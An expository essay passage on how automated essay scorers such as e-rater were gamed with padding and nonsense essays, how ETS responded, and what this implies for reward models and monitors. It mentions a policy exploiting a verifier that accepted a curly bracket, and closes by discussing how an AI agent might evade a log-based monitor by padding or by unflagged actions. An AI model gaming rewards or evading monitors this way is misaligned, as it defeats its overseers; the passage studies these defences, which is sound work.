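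Real exams also show signs of gaming. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human readers did. They suggested that coaching schools may teach candidates to memorise long passages, which e-rater would reward and a human reader might recognise as off topic. This explanation is uncertain, because the gap could also arise from e-rater missing many of the article and preposition errors that human readers notice.

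### Repairing the score afterwards

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, two of whom worked at ETS, responded to the nonsense essays by training a classifier to recognise them from e-rater's features. It separated them perfectly from sincere essays. It also did almost no harm to honest candidates. Of 434,656 real exam submissions, it flagged only 76, and human experts had already given all of them the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

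Perelman replies that the classifier addresses a problem that didn't exist, since no candidate can run his program during an exam. Candidates can still pad their essays and memorise rare words, and he doubts that the classifier would detect this. Cahill and colleagues accept that they dealt with only one strategy, and began work on a more general measure of whether the words in an essay belong together.

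By 2016, ETS had also added features for discourse coherence and the use of sources. According to Perelman's reading of Cahill and colleagues' data, this lowered the scores of nonsense essays on some tasks. Most received 3 or 4 on the two tasks that resemble the GRE's, but nearly all still received 5 out of 6 on a task that asks candidates to compare two sources. The added features made the score harder to game but did not make it depend on meaning.

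### Would a neural scorer do better?

A neural scorer learns directly from the text and has no short list of features for candidates to study. None of these tests tried the same nonsense on both e-rater and a neural scorer, so they cannot show which is easier to fool. Cahill and colleagues report a related comparison by Higgins and Heilman (2014), who tested three open-source systems for grading short answers. The researchers lengthened the answers, repeated words from the question or added general academic vocabulary. The effect on scores varied greatly between systems, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody can estimate a system's vulnerability from its design alone.

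Reward models offer some indirect evidence, since they are also neural networks that score writing. A modern language model would probably detect a nonsense essay. But training on human judgements does not remove the link between length and quality, as reward models' bias towards longer answers shows. A network can also have faults that no expert would have designed. E-rater rewarded long essays with impressive words, which critics could predict from its published features. The fine-tuned mathematics verifier that Huang and colleagues tested accepted a single curly bracket as a correct answer, and they discovered this only after a policy had exploited it.

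### Why additions help one defender and hurt the other

Malware features are only correlates too, since importing a particular function does not make a program malicious. Monotone detectors still work because their guarantee depends on which direction an attacker can change a feature, not on what the feature means. A malicious program has to keep the parts that make it suspicious, and adding other features to it cannot lower its score.

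Essay scoring offers no such advantage, because candidates want a higher score and adding text tends to raise it. A monotone rule would therefore protect padding instead of preventing it, and reversing the rule would give a blank page the best score. ETS could block one known tactic by giving no credit for length beyond 500 words, and could prove that further padding earns nothing from the length feature, but the first 500 words could still be nonsense.

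A policy that writes answers is closer to the exam candidate. It is trained to score highly, it can leave things out as well as add them, and it does not have to keep any incriminating part. The malware guarantee may carry over better to monitoring what an agent does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a detector that reads a log of a program's actions. New lines in the log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, but never lower it. If an AI agent could not edit its own log, it could not hide a suspicious action from this kind of monitor by adding harmless ones. It could still reach the same end through actions that the monitor had not learned to flag.
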